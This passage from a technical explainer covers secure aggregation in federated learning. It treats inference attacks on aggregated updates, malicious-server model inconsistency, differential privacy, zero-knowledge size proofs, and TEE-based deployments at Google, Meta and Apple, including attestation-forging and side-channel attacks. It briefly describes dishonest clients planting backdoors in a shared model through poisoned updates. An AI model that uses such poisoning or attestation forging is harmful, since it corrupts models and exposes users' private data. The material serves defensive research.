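| SwiftAgg+ | 0 | 4.98 | 0.025 | 5 |
| Two servers and a seed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With these settings, LightSecAgg fails if more than 60 clients are missing at recovery, while the protocol of Zhu and colleagues can lose up to 99 clients. The two-server method has the smallest upload because it gives up perfect secrecy and relies on two servers that don't collude.

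Zhu and colleagues also show that a protocol with perfect secrecy and protection against dropouts can't let clients skip the recovery step, even in rounds where nobody drops out. The masks must not cancel by themselves, because the server could then add up any selection of updates without the clients' involvement.

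## What can the sum still reveal, and can a dishonest client corrupt it?

Even if the cryptography works perfectly, the sum can reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, and sometimes a client's whole update, because secure aggregation hides only the individual updates. Adding noise to the sum can limit what it reveals but makes the model less accurate. A dishonest client can also corrupt the sum, because a mask hides a false update as well as an honest one. Clients can prove that their updates are not too large, which adds very little to the upload but requires a lot of computation. False updates of ordinary size still pass this check.

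### Comparing one round with another

Choi and colleagues tested an attack that uses one client's message to guess which images the client trained on. With unprotected updates, about 61–70% of the images it picked were training images. With masked updates the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. But the attacker in this test did not have the sum, which the server always sees.

Suppose the three clients from the earlier examples again hold 7, 12 and 5. All three take part in one round, and the server learns 24. Client 3 is offline in the next round, and the server learns 19. The difference, 5, is client 3's update.

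The server can isolate one client's update even when no two rounds differ by just one client. If it learns the sums for clients 1 and 2 (19), clients 1 and 3 (12) and clients 2 and 3 (17), it can compute $19 + 12 - 17 = 14$, which is twice client 1's update.

These calculations are exact only if the clients send the same updates each time. Normally the model changes between rounds, and the updates change with it. If clients 1 and 2 send 6 and 12 in the second round, the difference is 6 instead of 5. In a large group, the changes in hundreds of other updates can obscure the missing update.

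*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attacker that observes only the sums from many rounds. The attacker separates out a few features of each client's update and combines the evidence from all the rounds. This identified training records more accurately than trying to recover complete updates.

One defence is to divide the clients into fixed groups and always include or leave out a whole group. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) mentions this kind of partitioning as a remedy. If clients 1 and 2 always take part together, no combination of sums can separate them. Phones drop out too often for this to work reliably, but companies can manage it. In the consortium described in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), a dishonest participant could learn that some company had trained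 on a certain sample, but not which one, as long as all the companies joined every round.

### Recognising one update in a crowd

A single round can be enough for a server to tell which of two known possible updates from a client is in the sum. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) study this attack in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*. The two updates might come from training with and without a certain person's record. The other clients' updates act as noise, and the server knows roughly how much they vary.

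How well the server can do depends on the distance between the two candidates, measured against that noise:

$$\Delta = \sqrt{(x - x')^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x - x')}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the candidates and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the sum of the other updates. In one of the paper's test cases, every entry of every update is an independent, uniformly random number between −½ and ½, so the sum of $n$ such entries has variance $n/12$. If the candidates are as different as possible, they differ by 1 in each of $d$ entries, and $\Delta = \sqrt{12d/n}$.

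The table shows how often the best test would then recognise the right candidate if the server accepts a 1% false-alarm rate. The rates come from the paper's formula, which assumes the noise follows a bell curve. Ngo and colleagues found that this approximation is close to the exact answer even with only 20 other clients.

| Other clients | Parameters | $\Delta$ | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
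| 20 | 10 | 2.4 | 55% |
| 20 | 20 | 3.5 | 87% |
| 20 | 40 | 4.9 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 110 | Practically 100% |

Each parameter in the sum gives the server a little more information about individual clients, so the number of clients needed to hide any one of them grows in proportion to the size of the model. Real models have far more parameters than a round has clients.

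The table overstates the danger to a single record, because removing one record changes an update only slightly. If the candidates were a hundred times closer together in every entry, the last row would have a $\Delta$ of 1.1 and a detection rate of 11%, still eleven times the false-alarm rate. Ngo and colleagues also attacked real federated averaging on census records and handwritten digits, and found that the same test could have both few false alarms and few misses.

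A theorem in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) gives a similar condition for averages in general. A simple test can pick out contributors to an average of $n$ records, with a false-positive rate of at most $\beta$, once the number of values $d$ satisfies

$$d \ge C\left(n + \alpha^2 n^2 \log \tfrac{1}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ measures the error in the published average and $C$ is a constant. For a very accurate average, $d$ has to grow only in proportion to $n$. More error raises the requirement, which is why noise helps.

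### When the server chooses the model

A malicious server can do more than observe, because it also controls the model that clients train, and the model affects which entries of an update are zero. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a server can exploit this by sending different models to different clients. If every other client contributes zero at some position, the sum there is the victim's own value. The attack works regardless of how many clients take part, and even a perfect aggregation protocol doesn't prevent it.

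Clients can defend themselves by checking that they all have the same model:

- They can exchange short fingerprints (hashes) of the model before continuing, as Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, suggest.
- They can derive their pairwise masks from the fingerprint as well as the shared seed. The masks then cancel only between clients with the same model.
- They can send the fingerprint to a committee, which excludes any client whose fingerprint differs from the majority's. Ma and colleagues propose this for Armadillo, which has no pairwise masks.
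- In OPA, Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou have clients include the current model and round in what they encrypt for the committee, so the server can't reuse an old message in a different round.

A consistency check doesn't help if the server sends the same manipulated model to everyone. It also rules out training methods that deliberately give clients different models. Clients could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the model was correctly computed from the previous sum, but such proofs require a lot of computation. Checking for suspicious parameters requires less, though a client that receives only part of the model can't inspect the rest.

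*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* protects updates without inspecting the model. Each client adds an extra mask, shared with a committee, to each nonzero entry of its update and lists the positions of those entries. The committee releases the extra masks only for positions where at least $t$ clients contributed. If the server falsifies the lists, the released masks don't match the ones in the sum, and the values stay scrambled. However, the server and the committee learn which entries of each client's update are nonzero. The paper considers this a minor leak, but in a language model those positions can reveal words the user typed.

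### Noise that adds up

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn from the sum, whatever else the attacker knows. If $M(x)$ is the noisy result when a client sends $x$, then for any other update $x'$ and any set of results $E$,

$$P[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[M(x') \in E] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, changing one client's update can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is almost 3,000.

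The noise has to be large enough to cover the largest possible update, so clients first clip their updates, shrinking any that are longer than an agreed length $C$ to that length. For example, the update $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so with $C = 2$ the client multiplies it by 0.4 and sends $(1.2, 1.6)$.

In distributed differential privacy, each client adds a little noise to its update before masking it. Suppose the sum of 100 clients' updates needs noise with a standard deviation of 50, or a variance of 2,500. The variances of independent noise add up, so each client needs to add noise with a variance of only 25, or a standard deviation of 5. Without secure aggregation, the server would see each update separately, so every client would have to add the full noise. The noise in the sum would then have a variance of 250,000 and a standard deviation of 500, ten times as much. Ball, Bell-Clark and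 colleagues, in *Secure Stateful Aggregation*, call this difference critical for useful accuracy at scale.

The noise must be integer-valued to fit the modular arithmetic. For each parameter, a client could toss 100 fair coins and add the number of heads minus 50, which has a variance of 25. With 100 clients, the noise in the sum has the same distribution as the number of heads in 10,000 tosses minus 5,000.

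When a client drops out, its noise is missing from the sum. If 20 of the 100 clients disappear, the variance falls to 2,000 and the standard deviation to 44.7, about 11% less noise than planned. Noise from colluding clients doesn't protect the sum either, since they can tell the server what they added. Each client therefore has to add enough noise that the smallest possible number of honest survivors would reach the target variance of 2,500 on their own. In the earlier example with a malicious server and a threshold of 67, that number was 34, so each client would need a variance of $2{,}500/34 \approx 74$. If all 100 clients were honest and finished the round, the standard deviation of the noise would be 1.7 times as large as necessary.

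### What the noise costs

Clipping ensures that two possible updates from one client are never more than $2C$ apart. If the noise in each entry of the sum has a standard deviation of $2C$, then $\Delta$ is at most 1, no matter how many parameters the model has. A server that accepts 1% false alarms would recognise the right update at most 9% of the time. However, the evidence accumulates over rounds, so a client that takes part in 100 rounds needs ten times as much noise in each round for the same overall protection.

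This noise affects every parameter, so with a million parameters the noise vector is about 1,000 times as long as the noise in one entry, or $2{,}000\,C$. After averaging over 10,000 clients, its length is $0.2\,C$, a fifth of the longest permitted update. With five clients it is $400\,C$, which is consistent with the result in *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), where client-level noise made training diverge with five silos.

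The same paper measured how adding noise per record affected accuracy and leakage on Texas hospital records, using ordinary centralised training. Without noise, the model was right 53% of the time on new data, and an attack that tried to identify training records scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the attack's score fell to 0.55 and the model's accuracy to 42%. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) found that an attack combining several weak signals could still detect traces of membership under loose privacy settings, again in a test outside full federated learning.

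Noise also makes uploads larger, because the modulus must be large enough to hold the noisy sum. Suppose 1,024 clients each send an update with $2^{20}$ entries, all rounded to −1, 0 or 1. Each update then has a Euclidean length of at most 1,024, and each entry of the sum lies between −1,024 and 1,024, which takes 12 bits. For $\Delta \le 1$, each entry of the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 2,048, so each client adds noise with a standard deviation of about 64 to values no larger than 1. Allowing for six standard deviations on either side raises the requirement to 15 bits per entry, and the masked update grows from 1.57 to 1.97 megabytes.

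If clients clip only the length of their updates, the modulus must be even larger. An update of length 1,024 could have all of that length in a single entry, and if every client's update had it in the same entry, the sum could exceed a million, so covering this case takes 22 bits. The random rotation described earlier makes such concentrated updates unlikely, so in practice clients can use a smaller modulus. An occasional overflow damages the model but doesn't weaken privacy, because the server could have reduced the noisy sum modulo $R$ itself.

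Recent training methods improve accuracy under the same privacy guarantee by reusing noise across rounds. Suppose a server publishes a running total after each of 1,024 rounds. The first round's updates appear in every total, so independent noise for each total would have to be very large. The server can instead store noisy sums over blocks of rounds, arranged in a tree, and combine them into any total. Each update then appears in only about ten blocks.

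Ordinary secure aggregation can't reuse noise in later rounds without trusting the server, because the clients who generated the noise have left by then. Ball and colleagues have the server store the sums and the noise encrypted. Each group of clients passes shares of the key to the next, and the current group helps decrypt only the combination needed for that round. Their proof assumes that clients follow the protocol.

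### False updates behind the masks

Suppose honest clients send values from 0 to 15, and client 3 sends 25 instead of 5. The server receives 44 instead of 24. Three honest clients could have produced 44, so the server can't detect the change. If client 3 sent 30, the total would be 49 and the server could detect that a client had cheated, but not which one.

A dishonest client could multiply its update by the number of participants and so largely replace the average with a model of its own. It might do this to ruin the model or to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give wrong answers to certain inputs but otherwise work normally. A server that sees individual updates can reject oversized ones. Under secure aggregation, the updates are hidden, so clients have to prove that theirs are small enough.

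Bell and colleagues do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. ACORN adds them to SecAgg+ as follows:

1. Each client sends a commitment to its update and another to its total mask. A commitment is a short number that fixes a vector without revealing it, and here it takes 32 bytes however long the vector is.
2. The client proves that every entry of the committed update is in the permitted range.
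3. It proves that its masked update really is the committed update plus the committed mask.
4. All the clients together prove that their masks add up to the total that the server removes. They don't have to prove how they generated each mask, which would be far more expensive.

The range proof relies on the fact that a sum of squares can't be negative. If $x$ is an integer between 0 and 15, then $x(15 - x)$ is at least 0, and $4x(15 - x) + 1$ is always a sum of three squares. For $x = 5$,

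$$4 \times 5 \times 10 + 1 = 201 = 14^2 + 2^2 + 1^2.$$

For $x = 20$ the left side is −399, and three squares cannot add up to a negative number. The client commits to the three numbers being squared and proves that the equation holds. Modular arithmetic could make −399 look like a large positive number, so the client also proves that none of its numbers is large enough for the arithmetic to wrap around. A rough bound is enough, because the modulus is more than $2^{250}$.

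A limit on the length of the whole update works similarly. If the squared length may be at most 36, a client with the update $(3, 4)$ has a squared length of 25, which is 11 below the limit, and $11 = 3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2$. Every non-negative integer is a sum of four squares, so an honest client can always write the difference this way.

Proving a million equations separately would take a huge amount of data. RoFL, an earlier system that commits to every entry, needs 51 megabytes for an update with 262,000 entries. ACORN multiplies the equations by random weights and adds them into one. If any equation is false, the combined equation is almost certainly false too. The client then proves the combined equation using Bulletproofs, which repeatedly folds a long vector in half until a single number remains. Each fold adds two short values to the proof. For 262,144 entries, the proof takes about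 21 folds and 1.5 kilobytes.

These are the costs for 500 clients with 16-bit values, measured on a laptop:

| Entries | Unprotected update | ACORN upload | Client computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 33 KB | 54 KB | 4.4 s |
| 262,144 | 524 KB | 841 KB | 76 s |
| 1,048,576 | 2.1 MB | 3.4 MB | 296 s |

Nearly all of the extra upload consists of spare bits that secure aggregation needs anyway. The main overhead is computation. A phone took about three times as long as the laptop, so a million entries would take it about 15 minutes. In complete training runs, the proofs added 1–5% to each client's traffic. A round for one small image classifier went from 0.86 to 18.8 seconds, while a round for a text model that was already slow to train went from 285 to 520 seconds.

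### Getting a result in spite of cheaters

The basic version, ACORN-detect, can detect cheating but can't always identify the cheater, so the server has to abandon the round. ACORN-robust also makes neighbours commit to the masks they share. If two neighbours' commitments don't match, the server can find the cheater and remove its update, but this takes more rounds of communication as the number of clients grows. With 1,000 clients and updates of 262,144 entries, a client's traffic rises from 1.03 to 1.35 megabytes if up to 5% of clients may cheat and 5% may drop out, and to 14 megabytes if up to a third may cheat and a third may drop out.

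Armadillo needs only three rounds, and most clients take part only in the first. It hides each update with the same kind of lattice encryption as TAPAS, and each client gives a committee packed secret shares of its short key. The client proves that it encrypted an update of permitted size and that the shares belong to the right key. The committee then deals with two kinds of cheating:

- A client may send a committee member a bad share. The member shows the share to the server, which encrypts it again and compares the result with the client's original message. A false accusation would fail this test.
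- A committee member may return a wrong total. Suppose the correct totals lie on the line $7 + 3x$ modulo 31, and four members return 10, 13, 17 and 19. The first, second and fourth fit the line, and no other line fits more than two of the four values. The server can therefore ignore the 17 and still recover 7.

This works if dropouts and corrupt members together make up less than a third of the committee, and packing the shares lowers that limit somewhat. The same limit applies to the clients.

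Ma and colleagues estimate that with 1,000 clients, Armadillo spends 12 seconds waiting for messages and ACORN-robust spends 90 to 130. Including computation, Armadillo was five to seven times as fast. Nobody had implemented ACORN-robust, so its computation times come from counting and simulating its operations. The waiting times for both come from a network simulator. The ranking should still hold, because Armadillo needs only three rounds and ACORN-robust needs nine to thirteen.

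Armadillo's measurements cover only small updates. A client needed about 3 seconds for 1,024 entries and 18 seconds for 16,384. If the time grows in proportion from there, a million entries would take around 18 minutes. The upload is also much larger than ACORN's, because Armadillo encrypts each 16-bit value as a 253-bit number. An update with 16,384 entries would grow from 33 to 518 kilobytes, about 16 times the plain size, not counting the shares for a committee of 512. Ma and colleagues say a smaller modulus is possible but would require more proofs.

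Armadillo and ACORN-robust both assume an honest-but-curious server. ACORN-detect claims privacy against a malicious one, but Ma and colleagues dispute this. They object to the random-oracle proof described earlier because it chooses the masks afterwards, which is impossible once clients have committed to them. Their objection doesn't give a malicious server an attack, but it leaves the stronger guarantee uncertain until a different proof settles the matter.

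### What a size limit lets through

A proof of size doesn't show that an update came from honest training. A client can train on deliberately mislabelled data and still send an update that passes the size check. If the size limit is 1 and five of 100 clients push the model in the same direction, they can shift the average by 0.05 in every round. These shifts add up unless honest clients' updates counteract them.

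Honest clients' updates counteract an attack that affects common inputs, because their own data contradict it. Bell and colleagues review several studies that found limits on update size effective against attempts to replace the model or generally ruin it. But persistent backdoor attacks on rare inputs still work, because few honest clients have data on those inputs.

Limiting the size of each entry still allows a long update. If each of a million entries can be as large as 1, the update can have a length of 1,000. A limit on total length is much stricter, but the server has to choose it without seeing how long honest updates usually are. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which a limit that 90% of honest updates would meet stopped nearly all attacks based on enlarged updates.

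Distributed noise makes a strict limit harder to enforce. In the example with values of −1, 0 and 1, each client's update was at most 1,024 units long, but its noise would be about 65,500 units long. A limit on the noisy update would have to allow for both, so a dishonest client could leave out the noise and send a false update 64 times the intended maximum length. To prevent this, clients would have to commit to the update and the noise separately and prove that each is within its own limit.

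## How is the cost met across millions of phones?

Operators of large phone fleets have mostly handled the demands of secure aggregation by using it sparingly or by moving part of the work into secure hardware on the server. Google has deployed two generations of cryptographic secure aggregation, but their use was limited because phones had to stay online for several rounds. For some statistics, Google now has a protocol that lets a phone report its data in one message. It trains keyboard models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), using encrypted data that each phone uploads once. This is much faster, but it makes users' privacy depend on processors with known weaknesses.

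### What phones run short of

*Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's system for training models on phones. A phone takes part only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports similar rules for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. These rules protect the battery and the data allowance, but they make it hard to get many phones online together. The number of available phones varies with the time of day, and a phone may drop out as soon as its owner picks it up.

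Under these rules, the extra data is a minor problem. A mid-sized Gboard language model had 4.4 million parameters, and each round needed updates from 6,500 phones. With 16-bit values, the earlier traffic formula gives a transfer of 17.4 megabytes per client with SecAgg and 8.8 without it. The difference takes about four seconds at the 2 megabytes per second assumed earlier for 5G uploads, while rounds averaged about 18 minutes in one of Google's training runs without TEEs (3,000 rounds in 38 days).

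The server can spend much of a round waiting for slow phones. Training times on Meta's phones varied by a factor of more than 100. When the server waited for all 1,000 phones in a round, the average round lasted 21 times as long as the average phone's training. Up to 10% of the phones dropped out.

The usual remedy is over-selection, in which the server invites perhaps 30% more phones than it needs and discards the slowest updates. In Meta's test, this cut the time to process a million updates from 131 hours to 19. But the slowest phones often have the most training data, so the model learned less from them. Among the users with the most data, perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose from 47.8 to 73.2. Doubling the number of phones invited to each round from 1,300 to 2,600 shortened training by only 17% and increased communication by 73%.

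### Secure aggregation in Gboard

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google's training service applied secure aggregation only "when so configured". The first production model it reports training with secure aggregation had only about 1,000 parameters. Google used it to decide when to correct a word while the user was still typing it, and it worked as well as the version trained without secure aggregation. Google also trained models with 1.3 million and about 3 million parameters this way, with the help of SecAgg+.

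Xu and colleagues trained and deployed more than twenty Gboard language models with differential privacy, but used secure aggregation for only two, those for US English and European Spanish. They report that training with secure aggregation was "notably slower", but don't say by how much.

Differential privacy works best when rounds are very large and each phone contributes rarely. But large rounds are harder to run with secure aggregation, and in a small population they soon use up the phones that haven't yet contributed. Gboard had about 830,000 eligible phones for European Portuguese, so at 6,500 phones per round, every phone would have been used once after 128 rounds.

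The US English model trained with secure aggregation also had a much smaller privacy budget than the one trained without it, 0.25 instead of 1.31. These figures use zCDP, a version of differential privacy in which a smaller number means stronger protection. The budget was smaller because the model trained for 1,360 rounds instead of 2,800 and its phones waited six days between contributions instead of two, not because of secure aggregation. For Spanish, where both versions had a six-day wait, the budget was larger with secure aggregation (0.52) than without it (0.35).

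Google put differential privacy first because anyone can attack a published model, while only a closely guarded server handled the individual updates. That was reasonable, but it meant that most Gboard models relied on Google's access controls and code reviews to keep updates private. Where Google did use SecAgg, the privacy guarantee depended on the server being honest but curious and carrying out the key exchange correctly.

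Gascón and Raykova write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (May 2026) that Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale. They say its use has been limited because the protocols require phones to stay online for several rounds over long periods. The two generations are presumably SecAgg and SecAgg+, which both work this way.

### Papaya's seeds in an enclave

Meta avoided these rounds by using a TEE, whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. A phone needs evidence that it is talking to a real TEE with the right program inside. Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Analytics in Practice*, explain how Meta provides this through remote attestation:

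1. Meta makes the program available for inspection, along with its hash.
2. The TEE produces a signed report containing the hash of the program it is running and the material for a Diffie–Hellman key exchange.
3. The phone checks the signature and compares the two hashes. If they match, it sets up a shared key with the program and sends its data encrypted.

Papaya works like the earlier two-server design, with a TEE in place of the second server. Each phone sends its masked update to an ordinary server and the 16-byte seed of its mask to the TEE, which releases the total of the masks once enough updates have arrived. No phone has to wait for the others or have any information about them.

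Sending only seeds to the TEE also avoids a bottleneck. Moving 1,000 updates of 20 megabytes each into an Intel SGX enclave, the kind of TEE that Meta used, would take about 6.5 seconds. The seeds total only 16 kilobytes. However, the enclave still has to generate 20 gigabytes of masks, and transfer times don't include that work.

Because phones no longer depend on each other, Papaya can train without rounds. A phone starts whenever it is free, and the server updates the model after about every 100 contributions, giving less weight to those based on an old version. In tests on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones, this asynchronous training was up to five times as fast as training in rounds and needed about an eighth of the communication. Perplexity for the users with the most data fell to 38.5.

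Those gains come from dropping the rounds. They show what is ruled out by a protocol with several rounds such as SecAgg, which needs a fixed group of phones that stay until the end, but they don't measure the cost of secure aggregation.

### Statistics from SafetyCore

Phones' intermittent availability is much less of a problem for collecting statistics than for training. A phone may need to send only a few counts, and it doesn't have to send them within minutes. Meta's analytics system covers nearly 100 million Android phones, each running a background job at most twice a day. The system had collected 85% of the available data 16 hours after a query started and 96% after four days. Starting the process and contacting the server used most of the resources on the phone, so Meta has each phone answer many queries in one report.

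Google had also used TEEs for analytics. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system for Recorder, a voice-recording app on Google's Pixel phones. Users who opt in upload encrypted transcripts. A language model inside a TEE sorts the transcripts by topic, and only noisy totals leave the TEE. Anyone who broke into the TEE could read the transcripts.

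The system that Gascón and Raykova announced in May 2026 adds a layer of cryptography to prevent this. It serves Android System SafetyCore, a service that helps apps warn users about unwanted content without sending that content to Google. The developers want to know how often the warnings are right, and the new system gives them totals across many phones. It works as follows:

1. Each phone encrypts its statistics with a lattice scheme, much as in Willow, and sends them in a single message.
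2. The server adds up the messages inside a TEE, which proves to the phones that it is running the published program.
3. A small committee of phones holds the information needed to unlock the total. It helps the server to decrypt the total with noise added for differential privacy.

An intruder who broke into the TEE would find only encrypted reports, and colluding committee members would still need access to those reports. But the committee brings back some of the waiting, because its members have to respond after the other phones have left. Google spreads this work by asking each phone to serve only occasionally, when it is available.

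SafetyCore's system does not train models. Training would require much more work from the committees, because each of thousands of rounds would need a decrypted sum before the next could begin. At 18 minutes per round, the committees would have to respond about 80 times a day. Google has announced no measurements of the system's traffic or speed, so it is hard to tell how far it could scale beyond small statistics.

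### Training on the server instead

For training, Google chose a different design. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a system in which phones no longer train the model at all:

1. A group of TEEs runs a key service. Before uploading, a phone checks that a public log lists the service's software and an access policy naming the exact program that may process the data.
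2. The phone encrypts its training data with a key from this service, ties it to the policy, uploads it and leaves.
3. After collecting uploads for some days, Google starts the training program in another TEE, which can pass work to others. The key service gives decryption keys only to TEEs that prove they are running the software named in the policy.
4. The program trains the model and releases versions of it with noise added for differential privacy.

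The key service also prevents Google from rerunning part of the training to remove the noise. Suppose the program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart from any round between 200 and 205, but no earlier. Otherwise it could release the model from round 200 again with fresh noise, and averaging many such releases would reveal what the noise hid.

This design largely removes the upload problem, because text is much smaller than an update. Ten thousand words take about 60 kilobytes, less than a hundredth of the 8.8-megabyte update in the earlier example. The phone also doesn't have to download the model for training. But the raw training data now leaves the phone, which the original form of federated learning was meant to avoid. Google has redefined federated learning since 2024 to emphasise clients' control over how their data may be used, wherever the computation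 happens.

Daly and colleagues compare the new system with the old one on two Gboard models:

| Model | Measure | Old system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Phones that contributed | 8.5 million over 38 days | 17.8 million in about 6 days |
| Japanese | Average contributions per phone | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| English | Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| English | Privacy budget (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |

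The 38 days cover the whole training run, while the six days cover only data collection. The averages for both systems are calculated from 3,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed about as fast and corrected suggestions about as often with the new English model as with the old one.

### How much of the gain comes from dropping secure aggregation?

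Daly and colleagues don't say whether the old system used secure aggregation for these two models. They say Google had deployed SecAgg and Willow in that system, but in 2023 Google trained most Gboard language models without either. The comparison therefore can't show how much overhead secure aggregation adds.

Most of the gain in coverage has other explanations. Of the 35.5 million phones available during the old Japanese run, 20.5 million never received any work, because the server filled each round from whichever phones were online. Another 6.5 million received work but never finished it, for example because someone unplugged the phone. Both problems would occur in plain federated averaging. In the new system, phones can upload at any time, and preparing an upload takes much less work than training a model.

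The smaller privacy budget comes mainly from better scheduling. Because the server already has all the data, it can use every upload once before reusing any. The English model had 11.8 million uploads, enough for about 1,800 rounds of 6,500 uploads each. Over 5,000 rounds, each phone's data therefore appeared at most three times. In the old system, it could have appeared eight times, with as few as 561 rounds between uses. The old system would have needed 1.8 times as much noise to reach the same budget of 0.232.

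Secure aggregation would have added to the waiting if Google had used it, and Xu and colleagues found it slower. But collecting all the data in advance and training on it in one place would also have most of these advantages over ordinary federated averaging.

The new system has so far trained models with up to 10 million parameters, not much larger than Gboard's biggest language models in 2023, which had 6.4 million. Much larger models may need graphics processors inside the TEEs and faster communication between them.

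### What other large operators run

Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes how two servers, a "leader" and a "helper", together count which kinds of photo people take at popular places. Each server adds its own noise, so the result stays differentially private even if one of them adds none. The method for checking that phones send valid reports comes from Prio, the older two-server system that TAPAS was compared with. Apple used groups of 150,000 and has used the results since iOS 16 to choose key photos for people's albums.

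There is less evidence that Apple uses secure aggregation to train its models. In *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, an Apple case study on choosing apps, phones send model updates to a central server, which aggregates them "with privacy guarantees". Huba and colleagues noted in 2021 that Apple did not report using secure aggregation when it described its main training system.

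Large operators now also use TEEs to run AI models that are too big for a phone. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes such a service on AMD and NVIDIA hardware, and Apple and Google have similar ones. These services process one person's request at a time and do not aggregate updates, but they give all three companies a reason to keep investing in TEE hardware.

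Researchers at LY Corporation, the Japanese company behind the messaging app LINE, want to rely less on TEEs. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2026), a small, short-lived TEE produces proofs of what the server did, and some of the participating phones check them. This guards against forking attacks, in which a server starts two copies of a TEE from the same saved state to get two results with different noise. Google's key service deals with the same problem by keeping its own record of each program's progress.

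### How far to trust the hardware

TEEs can leak data even if no one breaks into them. The host machine can't read a TEE's memory directly, but it can observe side effects such as which memory pages the program uses and how it competes for the processor's cache. A language model looks up a row of parameters for each word, so the pattern of memory use could in principle reveal words someone typed.

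Google's researchers have helped document this problem. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for measuring such leaks on AMD's TEEs, and *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents one for Intel's. Google's training system uses both kinds of TEE. Chip makers generally leave protection against side channels to software developers, but the available defences either work only in particular cases or are too slow, according to *SNPeek*.

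An attacker who can forge attestation reports can do much more damage. AMD's chips sign their reports with a key derived from the firmware version and a secret seed inside the chip. The chip hashes the seed more times for older versions, so someone who breaks into old firmware can't compute a newer version's key. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the seed itself on EPYC Milan, the first generation of chips with this design. They loaded their own firmware through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They then exploited a gap in the chip's protection of the fuses that store the seed, which blocked programs from reading the fuses but not from writing to them.

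With the seed, they could forge a valid report for any firmware version, using software alone. AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But AMD can't change the flawed code after manufacture, and a forged report can claim to come from fully updated firmware. A policy that requires recent firmware, as Google's example policy does, would therefore also have to exclude Milan chips. Otherwise an attacker could pose as the approved training program and ask the key service for the keys to people's uploads.

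Other attacks require physical access to the machine. Shen and Qin list several, including Battering RAM, which uses a cheap device between the processor and its memory, and TEE.fail, which reads signals from the memory connection and has extracted a key that Intel's chips use for attestation. Google's design, described in *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), does not cover physical attacks, side channels or processor flaws. This is a serious gap when Google runs the data centre itself, because the party users most need protection from then has physical access to the machines.

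Cryptographic secure aggregation doesn't depend on server hardware in this way, but Eichner and colleagues point out that it is still vulnerable to fake clients and hard to combine with the best methods of adding noise. When Gboard used SecAgg, the server added the noise after seeing the exact sum, and users couldn't check that it did. In the TEE system, outsiders can read the program that adds the noise, and the guarantee holds even if every other phone is fake.

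TEEs also don't remove the risk that someone records the uploads and breaks the encryption later. In Google's training system, the attacker would get the training data itself instead of updates. The key service is supposed to make keys unusable after a set period, such as 30 days, but this doesn't help if an attacker can work out the keys without the service.

For most Gboard models, the TEE system is probably an improvement, because the realistic alternative was a server that could see individual updates. A curious employee or an ordinary intruder would now have to defeat the hardware as well. The change is harder to defend on privacy grounds alone for the few models that had secure aggregation, because a hardware failure could expose raw text that the old system never collected.

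Google can't simply add SafetyCore's extra layer to its new training system. That layer keeps individual reports encrypted even inside the TEE, which works because the server only needs their sum. A training program has to read each example to compute a gradient, so hiding the examples would require either cryptography that takes much more computation or moving the training back to the phones.

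## How is the cost met among a few institutions?

For ten hospitals or banks, secure aggregation adds about a quarter to each upload and very little else, so they can usually accept the overhead. Privacy is a bigger problem for small groups, because a sum of ten updates hides each one less well than a sum of thousands. The main alternative to masks is homomorphic encryption, which can keep even the sum from the server but usually makes uploads several times larger.

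### Ten hospitals and a large model

Suppose ten hospitals train a model with 100 million parameters and round each value to 16 bits. The earlier traffic formula gives a modulus of 655,351, so each masked value takes 20 bits. Every hospital uploads 250 megabytes instead of 200, plus about 2 kilobytes of keys and shares. On a 100-megabit line, the upload takes 20 seconds instead of 16.

Stronger keys add almost no communication here. Medium-strength ML-KEM keys add only 24 kilobytes per hospital. CIRG recommends the highest security level an application can support, which would raise this to about 31 kilobytes. Hospitals have good reason to follow that advice because medical records stay sensitive for decades.

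Recovering from a dropout also takes little time. If one hospital disappears after sharing its keys, the server must generate nine self-masks and nine pairwise masks, which takes about 36 seconds for a model of this size at the speed of the 2017 prototype. Dropouts should be rare because hospitals run servers on stable connections. If each of the ten hospitals were unavailable in 1% of rounds, independently of the others, more than three would be missing in about two rounds out of a million.

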